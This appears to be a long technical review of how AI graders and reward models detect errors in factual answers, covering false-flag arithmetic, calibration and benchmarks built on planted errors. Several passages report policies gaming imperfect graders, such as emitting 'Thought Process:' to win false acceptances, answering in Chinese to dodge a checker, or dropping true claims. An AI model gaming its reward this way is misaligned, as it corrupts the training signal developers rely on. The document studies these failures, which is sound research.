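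For each sentence in an answer, the grader first writes whether the sentence agrees with the supplied documents. It then reasons about whether the sentence is true and gives a verdict. Ma and colleagues trained the grader on human examples, then compared three rewards for further training with reinforcement learning. The first rewarded correct verdicts on truth. The second also gave half as much credit for correct verdicts on agreement with the documents. The third added a further reward for identifying a false sentence and a penalty for missing one.

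F1 on false sentences rose consistently only with the third reward, and fell with the other two as training continued. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the imbalance, since a grader can get most of the reward by calling almost every sentence correct.

The improvement was small, from 33.8% before reinforcement learning to 34.5% after. F1 on correct sentences stayed at about 92%. These scores imply that the final grader caught about 30% of false sentences, up from 29%, and wrongly flagged about 6% of correct ones, unchanged from before. If its false flags were independent, about half of all error-free answers with 11 sentences would receive at least one.

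The third reward directly encourages the grader to find errors. *ReCrit* also takes into account the harm that criticism can do to a correct answer. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, do not train a critic to judge other models. They train a model to decide whether to change its own answer after someone criticises it. The criticism may challenge the answer, support it or neutrally ask for another check, but it gives no information about the right answer. The reward depends on whether the answer was correct before and after:

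| First answer | Answer after criticism | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 |

A reward based only on the final answer would treat the first two cases the same, and likewise the last two. Under the four-case reward, the model scores 1.6 points lower for abandoning a correct answer than for keeping it, and 1.1 points higher for correcting a wrong answer than for leaving it wrong. The model should therefore need stronger grounds for changing an answer than it would if the two differences were equal.

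Xu, Zhou and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions in chemistry, biology and earth science. For Qwen3.5-9B, they measured the share of all questions on which the model changed its answer in each direction:

| Training | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Four-case reward | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| With adjusted weights for the four cases | 7.3% | 2.2% |
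| With more weight on the response to criticism | 8.1% | 1.7% |
| With a second model choosing the final answer | 13.5% | 4.6% |

The final-answer reward made the model change more answers, but the good and bad changes nearly cancelled out. With the four-case reward, the model corrected more wrong answers without a similar rise in harmful changes. The second model, which reads the candidate answers and chooses one, increased both kinds of change. The full system had the highest accuracy after criticism (55.6%, compared with 45.4% for the untrained model), but it also turned more right answers into wrong ones than the untrained model did.

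Developers could apply the same four cases to a critic by having a policy revise each answer in response to the critique. The critic would gain a point if "January 1923" became "January 1922", and lose one if a false complaint led the policy to change Thompson's correct age. Tang and colleagues' reward gives credit for successful revisions of faulty solutions, but it doesn't measure what a false complaint does to a correct one. In answers with many claims, developers would need to check each claim before and after the revision, because a revision can fix the date and introduce an error elsewhere.

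### Correcting the grader's own reasoning

All of these rewards depend on the outcome of the grading, so a grader that makes one mistake in a long chain of reasoning gets little information about where it went wrong. A policy has the same problem when one wrong date lowers the reward of a whole answer. *EDIT* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making a small correction to the grader's reasoning and leaving the answer under review unchanged.

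In one study, researchers trained Qwen3-8B to mark short exam answers according to an official mark scheme. In an example from the study, the grader gives an answer 2 marks out of 4 because it rejects two correct phrases that don't match the scheme's wording. The grader's first two reasoning steps are sound, and only the third needs correcting.

To find the faulty step, Wu and colleagues interrupt the grader after each one and read off the probability it gives to every possible mark. The average of these marks, weighted by probability, is the expected mark. Suppose the right mark is 4, with invented values for the grader's expectations:

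| After step | Expected mark | Distance from the right mark | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.4 | n/a |
| 2 | 3.7 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | +1.4 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | +0.3 |

Step 3 moves the grader furthest from the right mark, so it is the first candidate for correction. Among the steps that move the expected mark the wrong way, the method prioritizes those that seem to rely little on the student's answer, the mark scheme or the earlier reasoning. It measures this reliance by hiding each of the three in turn and checking how much less likely the step becomes.

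The model then rewrites the chosen step as one to three short steps, using a checklist of the points in the mark scheme. Wu and colleagues have the grader continue several times from the rewritten steps, and keep the correction if at least one continuation reaches the right mark. They train the grader on these repaired chains of reasoning and on ones that were right from the start. In a second stage, they use reinforcement learning, with more reward for marks closer to the right one and a penalty when the expected mark is too far from it during the reasoning.

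The table shows agreement with the reference marks, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. All the questions were new to the grader:

| Exam | Untrained | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Corrected reasoning | Both EDIT stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of Chinese history, geography and physics | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
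| British biology | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| British physics | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

The improvements are larger on the Chinese exams. The British test sets contain only two or three new questions per subject, though hundreds of students answered each one. On the history exam, agreement fell from 0.86 to 0.82 when Wu and colleagues left out the method for finding the right step.

The corrections can address cases where a grader rejected a correct phrase because of its wording, as in the example, or accepted a wrong one. On physics answers that deserved no marks, the grader trained on corrected reasoning withheld full marks in 64% of cases, while one trained on corrections that the model had located by reviewing its own reasoning gave them all full marks.

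Reaching the right mark doesn't prove that the corrected reasoning is sound. If a bad correction still leads to the right mark 20% of the time, at least one of four continuations will reach it in 59% of cases. The test also discards many examples, since 63% of the wrong gradings in biology and 76% in history produced no usable correction. The training data therefore favours mistakes that one local change can repair. A grader that wrongly rejects Thompson's age because it misread the sentence might provide a good example, but a grader that has never learned when he received the injection probably would not.

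## How graders come to reject correct answers, and what reduces it

When a grader wrongly rejects a phrase in a short exam answer, the student loses a mark or two. A long factual answer gives the same grader dozens of chances to make that mistake. If one flag is enough to reject the whole answer, one such mistake gets a correct answer rejected, even if the grader judges every other detail correctly.

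### How false flags add up over forty claims

Suppose a grader flags each correct claim with probability f, independently of the others. The share of clean answers with n claims that it rejects is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A grader that wrongly flags 1% of correct claims will reject 33% of answers that contain 40 claims, all correct. At 2%, it will reject 55%. To reject only 5% of these answers, it can wrongly flag only about 0.13% of correct claims, or one in nearly 800.

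How many rejections are justified also depends on the base rate, the share of answers that contain an error in the first place. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 answers contain one error each, and the grader flags that error 80% of the time:

| False flags per correct claim | Clean answers rejected (of 900) | Faulty answers rejected (of 100) | Rejected answers that contain an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13% | 46 | 81 | 64% |
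| 0.5% | 164 | 84 | 34% |
| 1% | 298 | 86 | 22% |
| 2% | 499 | 91 | 15% |

At 1%, nearly four out of five rejected answers contain no error. In six or seven of the 86 faulty answers, the grader missed the real error and flagged something else. If half of the 1,000 answers contained an error, 72% of the rejections would be justified. The same grader therefore looks much better on a test set with many faulty answers.

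False flags may not be independent. At 1% per claim, a clean answer gets 0.4 false flags on average whether or not they are, so the share of clean answers rejected is 0.4 divided by the average number of false flags in a rejected one. If the flags are independent, that average is 1.2 and the grader rejects 33% of clean answers. If they came in clusters of four, it would reject only 10%. The share is highest, at 40%, when no clean answer gets more than one false flag, so independence is close to the worst case.

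Clustered flags are harder to remove, though. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* splits a grader's errors into a systematic part and a part that varies between runs. Averaging several runs reduces only the part that varies. If a grader misreads the sentence about Thompson's age every time, a majority vote over five runs will still flag it. Asking other models may help less than expected, since Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine judges based on leading models provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

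In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case of clustering. They asked AI agents to write programs that check whether other agents have completed a task, such as cancelling a booking or fixing a bug. All 19 models they compared wrote programs that were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Programs by the best model, GPT-6-astra, rejected 95% of invalid solutions but accepted only 67% of valid ones. In the records of nine models they analysed in more detail, 88% to 96% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to their task and therefore had J = 0.

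### How training makes a grader too suspicious

Training on minimal pairs makes errors look common, because half of the answers contain one, whereas in use it might be one in ten. This inflates the grader's estimated probability of an error just as a weight of 9 on faulty answers would. If the errors in training and use are otherwise alike, an estimate of 50% corresponds to a real chance of 10%, and an estimate of 80% to about 31%.

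Too few clean answers in training can also make a grader flag too much, as happened to the detector in *SHAM-Bench*. General language models seem to do this even without such training. *CLFEC* (2026), a test of error correction in Chinese professional writing, reports that models made the most false corrections per text when the text had no errors. They often changed the style when they had nothing obvious to fix, even when the instructions ruled this out.

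A prompt that presumes an error can make graders reject more correct answers. "This answer contains one error. Find it" is true of every edited answer in the training data but false for most answers in use. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, gave six models 123 short passages containing three to seven grammatical errors each. Telling the models that a passage had errors, instead of asking whether it did, raised the average number they reported by less than one. Stating the number of errors had a much larger effect on the GPT and Claude models, which reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors when the stated number rose by four. The two Gemini models reported only 0.1 to 0.2 more.

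When Yang asked GPT-4o neutrally about errors in a passage that had four, it found one. When told there were six, it repeated that one and invented five more, including four spaces that weren't in the text. CriticGPT's invented bugs may have a similar cause, since its search made it keep adding comments. But all of Yang's passages contained errors, so the experiment doesn't show how often a prompt that presumes an error leads a model to reject correct text. A simple precaution is to ask the model first whether there is any error and to leave the text alone if it finds none, as *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification* (2025) proposes for correcting speech transcripts.

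A grader can also learn to reject surprising details, because replacing a true detail usually makes the text less plausible. For example, it might reject the true statement that Banting shared his Nobel Prize money with Best, which sounds like something an editor might have invented. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that worked without reference answers and rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter. The verifier may have rejected answers because they were surprising, or it may have been unable to solve the hard problems itself.

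Finally, too many near-misses can damage performance on easy cases. The evidence comes from search models, not graders. Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026), in *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, trained a small model to find copies of a mathematics problem that use different wording. The correct matches in training were thorough rewrites by a language model. The near-misses were copies with a small edit that changed the problem. The table shows how often the right problem came first in the search results:

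| Training data | Benchmark's hard test | Exact reprints | Near-misses made without a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites only | 0.04% | 100% | 42% |
| With some near-misses | 21% | 90% | 38% |
| With more near-misses | 27% | 79% | 31% |

The near-misses raised the score on the benchmark, which another language model had built in the same way. But the model then failed to recognise some problems that were repeated almost word for word, and it got worse at telling apart near-misses of a different origin. It may have learned to treat nearly identical wording as a sign of a wrong match, since only wrong matches had such wording in training. If so, that is another reason to include neutral edits when training a grader.

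### Clean twins and neutral edits

The easiest clean example to obtain is the original version of each faulty answer, before the error was inserted. Thompson's age appears in both versions of the insulin answer and is labelled correct in both, so flagging it raises the grader's loss each time. Such pairs also discourage the grader from flagging unusual but true details, provided that someone has checked the original. But half the answers in the paired data still contain an error, which is a higher share than in use. Developers can add unpaired clean answers until the shares match, or keep the even split and raise the probability of error at which the grader rejects an answer. In the example above, when the grader gives a 90% probability of error, the real chance is 50%.

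Twins also can't teach a grader to accept other correct wordings, because each twin shows only one. The grader also needs neutral edits, which change the wording but not the meaning, labelled as correct. An example is "in the first month of 1922". These edits serve the same purpose for a span detector or a critic as Crome's tie labels do for a reward model.

The size of the neutral edits probably matters. Habibullah and colleagues also tried near-misses made by a computer algebra system. With these, the model found only 63% of exact reprints when the correct matches were thorough rewrites. It found all the exact reprints when the correct matches were light rewordings, made by translating the problem into another language and back. Light rewordings did not help consistently when a language model wrote the near-misses, but the result suggests that neutral edits should be about as small as the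 planted errors.

Without such variation, a grading program can reject valid solutions. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, a program had to check an exchange involving three office items, but its keyword list omitted "headphones", so it counted only two items and rejected all nine valid solutions. Yin and colleagues closely examined 16 faulty programs and found that the agents' own tests had not exposed the problem. Half of the agents had tested only solutions that their program already allowed, and the other half had never seen a valid solution pass. A grader for factual answers needs the same two tests, first on a clean answer and then on correct variants that it hasn't seen. Yin and colleagues did not test whether this advice produces better programs.

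### Setting the cutoff on clean answers

Developers can choose the cutoff from the over-rejection rate they are willing to accept. They run the grader on a separate set of clean answers and record the highest error probability it gives to any claim in each answer. For a 5% rate, they set the cutoff so that only 5% of these highest probabilities exceed it. This accounts for dependence between flags because the unit is the whole answer. With 1,000 clean answers, the true rate would probably lie between 4% and 6%. With 60, even zero rejections would be compatible with a true rate of almost 5%.

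The cutoff applies only to answers like the ones used to set it. A grader that wrongly flags 0.13% of correct claims rejects about 1% of fully correct answers with ten claims, 5% with forty and 10% with eighty. The answers also change when a policy learns from the grader. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Developers who use a grader in training should therefore repeat the calibration on the policy's current answers.

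A higher cutoff also misses more errors. *Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same tradeoff in a rule-based error detector, where one parameter sets how aggressively it flags. Suppose the grader's scores for correct and wrong claims follow two bell curves of equal width, and it catches 80% of errors while flagging 1% of correct claims. Raising the cutoff until it flags only 0.13% of correct claims reduces the share of errors it catches to about 56%. For whole answers with forty claims, J is 0.53 at both cutoffs, but over-rejection falls from 33% to 5% while missed errors rise from 14% to 42%.

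### Checking each flag against evidence

A second check can reduce false flags without losing as many real ones. Suppose it clears 90% of the false flags and confirms 95% of the real ones. The rate of false flags falls from 1% to 0.1% per claim, and the grader still catches 76% of errors. It rejects 4% of clean answers, and 69% of the answers it rejects contain an error, up from 22%. The check adds little work because only flagged claims need it. Gupta and Joshi report that TinyV, a method that consults a small model only when a rule-based checker rejects a mathematical answer, improved the trained policy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made training steps 6% longer. They note that nobody has reported how many wrong answers the small model accepts.

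This arithmetic assumes that the second check adds information. If both models wrongly believe that Thompson was 14, the second will confirm the false flag. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) deliberately over-corrects grammar, then filters the changes. Its own filtering method worked, but filtering with a prompted language model instead lowered overall performance.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when a second opinion helps a judge. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, another copy of it acted as a critic by agreeing or disagreeing with the solution, and a weaker model gave the verdict. In three of five combinations of models, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points with the critic, while the share of correct solutions it rejected stayed about the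 same. In the other two, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to repeat its opinion instead of checking it.

For a disputed date, the judge should therefore see the document that settles it as well as the critic's opinion. *CLFEC* describes an agent that ran another search when its sources conflicted, found that one was out of date, and kept the correct original text.

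### Giving partial credit instead of rejecting the answer

A false flag does less damage if it takes away a fortieth of the score instead of all of it. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of correct claims, a fully correct insulin answer would score 99% on average, whereas under the strict rule it has a 33% chance of scoring zero.

But a real error also lowers the score only slightly. If the grader catches it 80% of the time, the answer with the wrong date averages 97%, two percentage points below the correct answer. That difference can still affect training, because GRPO usually divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group. A bigger concern is that padding can raise the score without fixing the error. An answer with one detected error among 40 claims scores 97.5%, and adding 40 easy true claims raises that to 98.75%.

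A mathematics experiment by Gupta and Joshi supports using a weak grader's verdicts as partial evidence. The policy learned from a vote among its own answers, and a verifier helped decide how much each vote counted. Only 25% to 39% of the answers the verifier accepted were correct, yet weighting the votes beat a simple majority in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding the answers the verifier rejected made the results worse.

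### The price of catching more errors

The mathematics reward model AceMath-7B-RM is a clear example of an overly strict grader. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) estimated the error rates of several existing reward models, including this one, on labelled answers. Gupta and Joshi report that AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of deliberately corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Lowering the passing score would presumably have made it accept more of both. The 2.0% may also understate how often it accepts wrong answers, since corrupted answers can be easier to recognise than a model's own mistakes.

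The opposite shift occurred when *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* replaced exact text matching with a looser rule. The looser rule rejected 19 of the 115 correct answers, down from 48, but accepted two of the 26 wrong ones. J rose from 0.58 to 0.76, so the looser rule was better by that measure.

Dücker and colleagues, who call the two failures over-acceptance and over-rejection, found that the shift in Gandalf's errors after a change of model was not unique to GPT-6.1-Sol. It also occurred with GPT-5.4, and in Archipelago, a grader that reads text extracted from the files instead of opening them. The table shows the changes on 2,464 investment-banking criteria when they replaced Gemini 3 Flash:

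| Grader | New model | Change in over-acceptances | Change in over-rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | GPT-6.1-Sol | −92 | +155 |
| Gandalf | GPT-5.4 | −78 | +44 |
| Archipelago | GPT-5.4 | −27 | +238 |

All three changes made the grader stricter, but they differed greatly in how many over-rejections they added. With GPT-5.4, Gandalf avoided most of the over-acceptances that it avoided with GPT-6.1-Sol, while adding less than a third as many over-rejections. Instructions can also change how strict a grader is. Written guidance on banking conventions made Gandalf mark criteria as unmet 2.2 percentage points more often, with no clear change in F1. Developers should therefore measure over-acceptance and over-rejection rates again after changing the model or the prompt.

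### What each failure does to the trained model

When the grader supplies the reward, it rewards false statements if it misses errors and withholds credit from good answers if it rejects too much. With AceMath's error rates, correct answers would receive an average reward of 0.61 and wrong ones 0.02. The difference, 0.59, is J, which scales the learning signal when errors are random. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that such errors make the policy settle at a lower success rate than it would with a perfect grader, but still above where it started. By estimating the two error rates and correcting for them, they raised accuracy by up to 6.7 percentage points in mathematics and 1.5 in code. The correction assumes that errors depend only on whether the answer is right, which isn't true of a grader that tends to reject answers containing exact dates.

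False acceptances seem to do more harm than false rejections. In a code experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, training with a perfect grader gave a score of 20.8. At J = 0.3, the score fell to 16.0 when most of the grader's errors were false rejections and to 14.6 when most were false acceptances. One policy learned to trigger false acceptances with typical opening phrases, and 94% of its outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

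A policy can also learn to avoid false rejections. In another experiment, the checker rejected answers in English, so the policy began answering in Chinese. With factual answers, it could make fewer claims. If the checker wrongly flags 1% of correct claims, an error-free answer with ten claims passes 90% of the time, compared with 67% for one with forty. The policy could therefore get about a third more reward by leaving out thirty true claims.

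These effects on long answers are predictions. Most of the training studies that Gupta and Joshi surveyed are about mathematics, and 44 of the 46 that train a policy use a Qwen model.

Other results suggest that training can tolerate some random grading errors. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and rewarded each program for the share of its three tests that it passed. In some runs, they reversed every test result for randomly chosen groups of programs. With 20% of groups reversed, the average score on new problems stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0% reached with correct rewards. It fell by about two points at 30% and by much more from 40%. These estimates are uncertain, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

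Reversing the rewards for a whole group is a mild form of noise. It flips the sign of every advantage in the group, so at a rate of 20% the correct signal still outweighs the reversed one by four to one. Reversing individual test results, which is closer to falsely flagging individual claims, did more harm. At a rate of 10%, the final score was 85.2%, compared with 88.3% when whole groups were reversed and 88.4% with correct rewards. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted their results. The best score during training was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge but only 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 90.0% for real tests. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, so a low rate of rejecting correct results was not enough to ensure a high score.

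The design can't show which failure is worse. Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, but made one random decision for all the correct results in a group and another for all the wrong ones. Let a be the chance of rejecting all the correct results and b the chance of accepting all the wrong ones. Leaving aside penalties for badly formatted answers, there are three possible outcomes:

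| Effect on the learning signal | Probability | With a = 30% and b = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | (1 − a)(1 − b) | 63% |
| Reversed | ab | 3% |
| Erased, because all rewards are equal | a + b − 2ab | 34% |

Swapping a and b changes none of these probabilities, so the policy gets the same signal whether the grader mostly misses errors or mostly rejects correct work. Plesner and colleagues also drew new random errors each time a problem came up, whereas a grader that has learned to penalise exact dates would do so every time.

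## Testing graders with planted errors

Developers who use a grader to supply rewards need to know how often it misses errors and how often it rejects correct text. Planting errors lets them measure both rates, because each altered answer has a known error and is paired with a version without it. In many published tests, however, the grader only has to pick the better of two answers, which it can do well without being able to tell whether either one contains an error.

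### Judging each answer separately

A sound test shows the grader one answer at a time, mixed in with others, and doesn't reveal that the answer belongs to a pair. For the insulin pair, the grader judges the 1923 version in one run and the 1922 version in another. Over many pairs, developers can then report four figures:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Errors caught | Altered answers that the grader rejects, divided by all altered answers |
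| Errors located | Altered answers in which it flags the planted error, divided by all altered answers |
| Clean twins rejected | Clean twins that it rejects, divided by all clean twins |
| Correct claims flagged | Correct claims that it flags in altered answers, divided by all correct claims in those answers |

The share of errors caught can be misleading on its own. The grader from the earlier example flags 80% of wrong claims and 1% of correct ones. Among altered answers with 40 claims, it rejects about 86% but locates the error in only 80%. It also rejects 33% of the clean twins, so J is only 0.53.

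The test also needs enough pairs to distinguish graders of similar ability. If a grader locates the error in 80 of 100 altered answers, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%, so two graders that differ by five points on such a test may be equally good.

A correct ranking doesn't settle any of the four figures. Suppose a reward model gives the 1922 version 3.1 and the 1923 version 2.9, as in the earlier example. What follows depends on the pass mark:

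| Pass mark | 1922 version (3.1) | 1923 version (2.9) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Passes | Passes | The grader misses the error |
| 3.0 | Passes | Fails | Both judgements are right |
| 3.5 | Fails | Fails | The grader rejects the clean twin |

The ranking is correct in every row. If a grader gives each answer a fixed score and uses a single pass mark, a correct ranking means it can get at most one of the two judgements wrong. A critic that writes its verdicts can rank the pair correctly and still get both wrong. If it sees the two versions side by side, it may notice that only the dates differ and correctly choose 1922. When it judges them separately, it may pass the 1923 version because the date looks plausible, and reject the 1922 version because in that run it wrongly decides that Thompson was 14.

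*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark, contains an example of a correct ranking that is nearly meaningless. It compares two answers about Schrödinger's cat that differ in one word. The correct answer says the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and the false one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". A reward model gave the correct answer 4.48 and the false one 4.47. RM-Bench counts this as a success because its accuracy measure depends only on which answer scores higher. The same model gave 4.66 to a longer version of the false answer, so any pass mark that accepted the correct answer would also accept that one.

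Liu, Yao and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models on conversation, code, mathematics and safety. The model with the highest average score ranked 75% of pairs correctly when both answers had the same style, but 47% when the wrong answer was longer or had more formatting. Those models are now old, but the result still shows why a test should record the size of the gap as well as its direction.

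### Scores that fall as errors accumulate

Some researchers plant more and more errors in the same answer and check whether the grader's score keeps falling. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) started with 100 questions and reference answers of 250 to 700 characters. For each question, a language model wrote a correct paraphrase and four increasingly false versions. The researchers calculated the correlation between the level of corruption and the grader's score. A value of −1 means that the score falls in a straight line as the level of corruption rises.

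Methods that split each answer into claims and compared them with the reference answer reached correlations of −0.82 to −0.87. Language models that judged the whole answer against the reference reached −0.62 to −0.74. The whole-answer judges were all open models that are now dated, and the claim-based methods mostly used different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the answer.

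More importantly, a strong correlation doesn't show that a grader catches a single error. Two invented graders make this clear:

| Grader | A0 | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the errors in A1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.97 |
| Gives zero to any answer with an error | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.71 |

Correlation is higher when a grader's scores reflect the number of errors, which makes it useful for comparing systems, but it can't replace a test on answers with one error. The grader in the top row can't distinguish the correct answer from the least corrupted one, yet its correlation is stronger than that of any method in the study. The grader in the bottom row always correctly identifies whether an answer contains an error, but its correlation is no better than that of the whole-answer judges.

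Even the mildest corruption, A1, can be easier to catch than the error in a good minimal pair. In one example by Gharsallah and colleagues, A1 changes the adoption date of the US Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, 1776. It still states that Congress had voted for independence "two days earlier, on July 2", so a grader can find the error by arithmetic. Developers could show how sensitive a grader is to small errors by reporting how often it rejects A1 and how often it accepts A0.

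Gharsallah and colleagues also describe BUMP, a set of 889 minimal pairs of news summaries with errors introduced by hand. The methods that best separated correct from incorrect summaries were not always the most consistent at scoring the correct summary in each pair higher. This is further evidence that ranking a pair and judging its members separately are different abilities.

### Clean twins and harmless rewrites

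A grader can catch nearly every planted error simply by being strict. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo write answers to prompts on facts, reasoning, writing and following instructions, then plant errors in them. People checked every altered answer. To control for strictness, the researchers included 516 harmless rewrites, which should keep the same score.

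In one setting, the grader scored the original and the changed answer separately, and a change in the score counted as a reaction. In another, the grader also saw the original as a reference, and withholding full marks counted as a reaction. For answers with factual errors, the results were:

| Grader | Reacted to factual errors | Reacted to harmless rewrites | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
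| GPT-4-Turbo, simple instructions | 46% | 29% | 17 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, with a scoring guide | 27% | 4% | 23 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, with the reference answer | 89% | 37% | 52 |
| Llama-3-70B, with the reference answer | 99% | 87% | 12 |

Llama-3-70B caught almost all the errors but gave full marks to only 13% of the harmless rewrites. GPT-4-Turbo caught fewer errors with the scoring guide than without it, but the difference between the two rates was larger. The differences are approximate because the harmless rewrites came from all four kinds of task. These graders are long out of date, but the test design is still useful. A test for the insulin answer should include both the original wording and a neutral edit, such as "in the first month of 1922".

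Answers that don't repeat a planted error may still contain other errors, so they need checking before a grader is blamed for rejecting them. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) planted errors in source passages, had GPT, Grok and Gemini models write answers from them, and used the same models to judge each answer against the original passages. People then reviewed 25 apparent false alarms, in which a judge had flagged an answer that did not repeat the planted error, and found none that were genuine. In most cases the answer contained another factual error, and the rest were labelling mistakes or unclear cases.

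The reviewed cases were not a random sample, so they don't show that false alarms are rare in general, but they do show that an answer without the planted error can still contain other errors. An unnoticed error that appears in both copies has little effect on how a grader ranks them. When the grader judges each copy separately, however, finding that error counts against it.

Selvam and Ghosh also found that judges flagged 85% of the answers that gave only the planted value, but 67% of those that gave both the planted value and the original. Some graders might therefore find it harder to flag an insulin answer that dates the injection to January 1922 in one paragraph and January 1923 in another than one that gives only 1923, even though the contradiction is visible in the text.

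### Finding the right error

A grader can reject an altered answer without finding the error. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o plant one error in explanations of three to five sentences. Seven models then chose the better of two versions and gave a reason. When a model chose correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether its reason identified the relevant error or difference, or merely restated the choice.

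On a set of harder pairs, each of which at least one of the seven models had gotten wrong, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a supporting reason for 83% of its correct choices, compared with 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. More than half of Flash's correct choices could therefore have been guesses or had grounds that it didn't state. Its explanations would be much less useful for correcting answers than its accuracy suggests.

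Accuracy also depends on the kind of error. On the harder pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall accuracy, at 90%, but it chose correctly in only 59% of pairs where the error was a missing qualification. Across the seven models, those that did best on factual errors tended to do worst on missing qualifications. When a second model planted the errors, the accuracy figures changed, but the judges' ranking on factual errors stayed much the same.

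For a span detector, developers have to decide how much the marked text must match the known error. Belikova and Rykov compared several measures, each of which combines precision P and recall R into an F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For exact match, P is the share of predicted spans that have the same boundaries as a reference span, and R is the share of reference spans that the detector matched this way. Marking "1923" scores zero if the reference span is "January 1923".

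Character overlap ignores the boundaries and counts characters. If A is the set of characters that the detector marked and B is the set in the reference, the formula becomes

Character F1 = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The third measure, Span Coverage F1, is Belikova and Rykov's own proposal. P is the share of predicted spans that lie entirely inside a reference span, and R is the share of reference spans that contain at least one predicted span. The aim is to avoid penalizing a detector for marking a more specific part of the error than the annotator did.

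If the reference for the insulin answer is "January 1923", the measures give very different results:

| Text that the detector marks | Exact match | Character F1 | Span Coverage F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1923 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1923 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Only the "1" in 1923 | 0 | 0.15 | 1 |
| The whole sentence about the injection | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |

The third row shows the weakness of Span Coverage, which gives full credit for marking a single character in a span. Belikova and Rykov confirmed this on real annotations, where marking one character in each reference span covered 3% of the wrong text on average but scored a perfect 1.00 on Span Coverage and 0.06 on character F1. They therefore recommend reporting Span Coverage alongside a measure of overlap.

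Scores also depend on the unit of annotation. In one illustration, the same prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference marks characters, words, names or sentences and on the measure used. An F1 of 70% on one dataset can't be compared with 70% on another unless the unit and the measure are the same.

People disagree about boundaries too. Belikova and Rykov compared each annotator's marks with those of a majority of the other annotators and found an average character F1 of 0.65 and an exact match of only 0.29. A detector with a character F1 of 0.65 on such data might be about as good as a typical annotator.

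Planted errors reduce this problem because the editor records exactly which words changed. A grader could still reasonably mark the wrong date as either "1923" or "January 1923". A simple rule would count the error as located if the marks include the changed word and don't extend to another claim. These F1 scores can't be used on clean twins, because a clean answer has no reference spans and calculating recall would require dividing by zero. Developers have to report false flags on clean twins separately.

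### False statements in long answers

Most of these tests use short texts, but *Long-form RewardBench* includes a needle test, in which the grader has to find a small error in a long answer. Huang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 answer 100 questions at each length from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, in steps of 1,000. In each of the resulting 7,200 pairs, one answer has a false statement where the other has a true one or, to test safety, a harmful statement where the other has a harmless one.

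GPT-4o did worse on longer answers and on errors in the middle, while the Skywork reward model did better on errors near the end. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the Skywork model's training pairs differed mostly in their later parts. Another possible reason is that reward models usually calculate the score from the last token's representation, where details from the end may be easier to recover.

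The test only partly resembles the insulin problem because it inserts one error per 1,000 tokens. An 8,000-token answer would contain eight errors, so only the shortest answers would test whether a grader can find a single one.

The number of pairs points to a different possibility, though. One pair for each answer would give only 1,600 pairs. A separate pair for each insertion would give

100 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) × 2 = 7,200

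which is exactly the reported total. If each pair contained just one of the insertions, the long cases would be single-error tests after all. Anyone who reuses the data should check this first, because it changes what the results mean.

The results may also not be typical of current graders. Both graders tested are now old, and one of them, GPT-4o, wrote the false factual statements.

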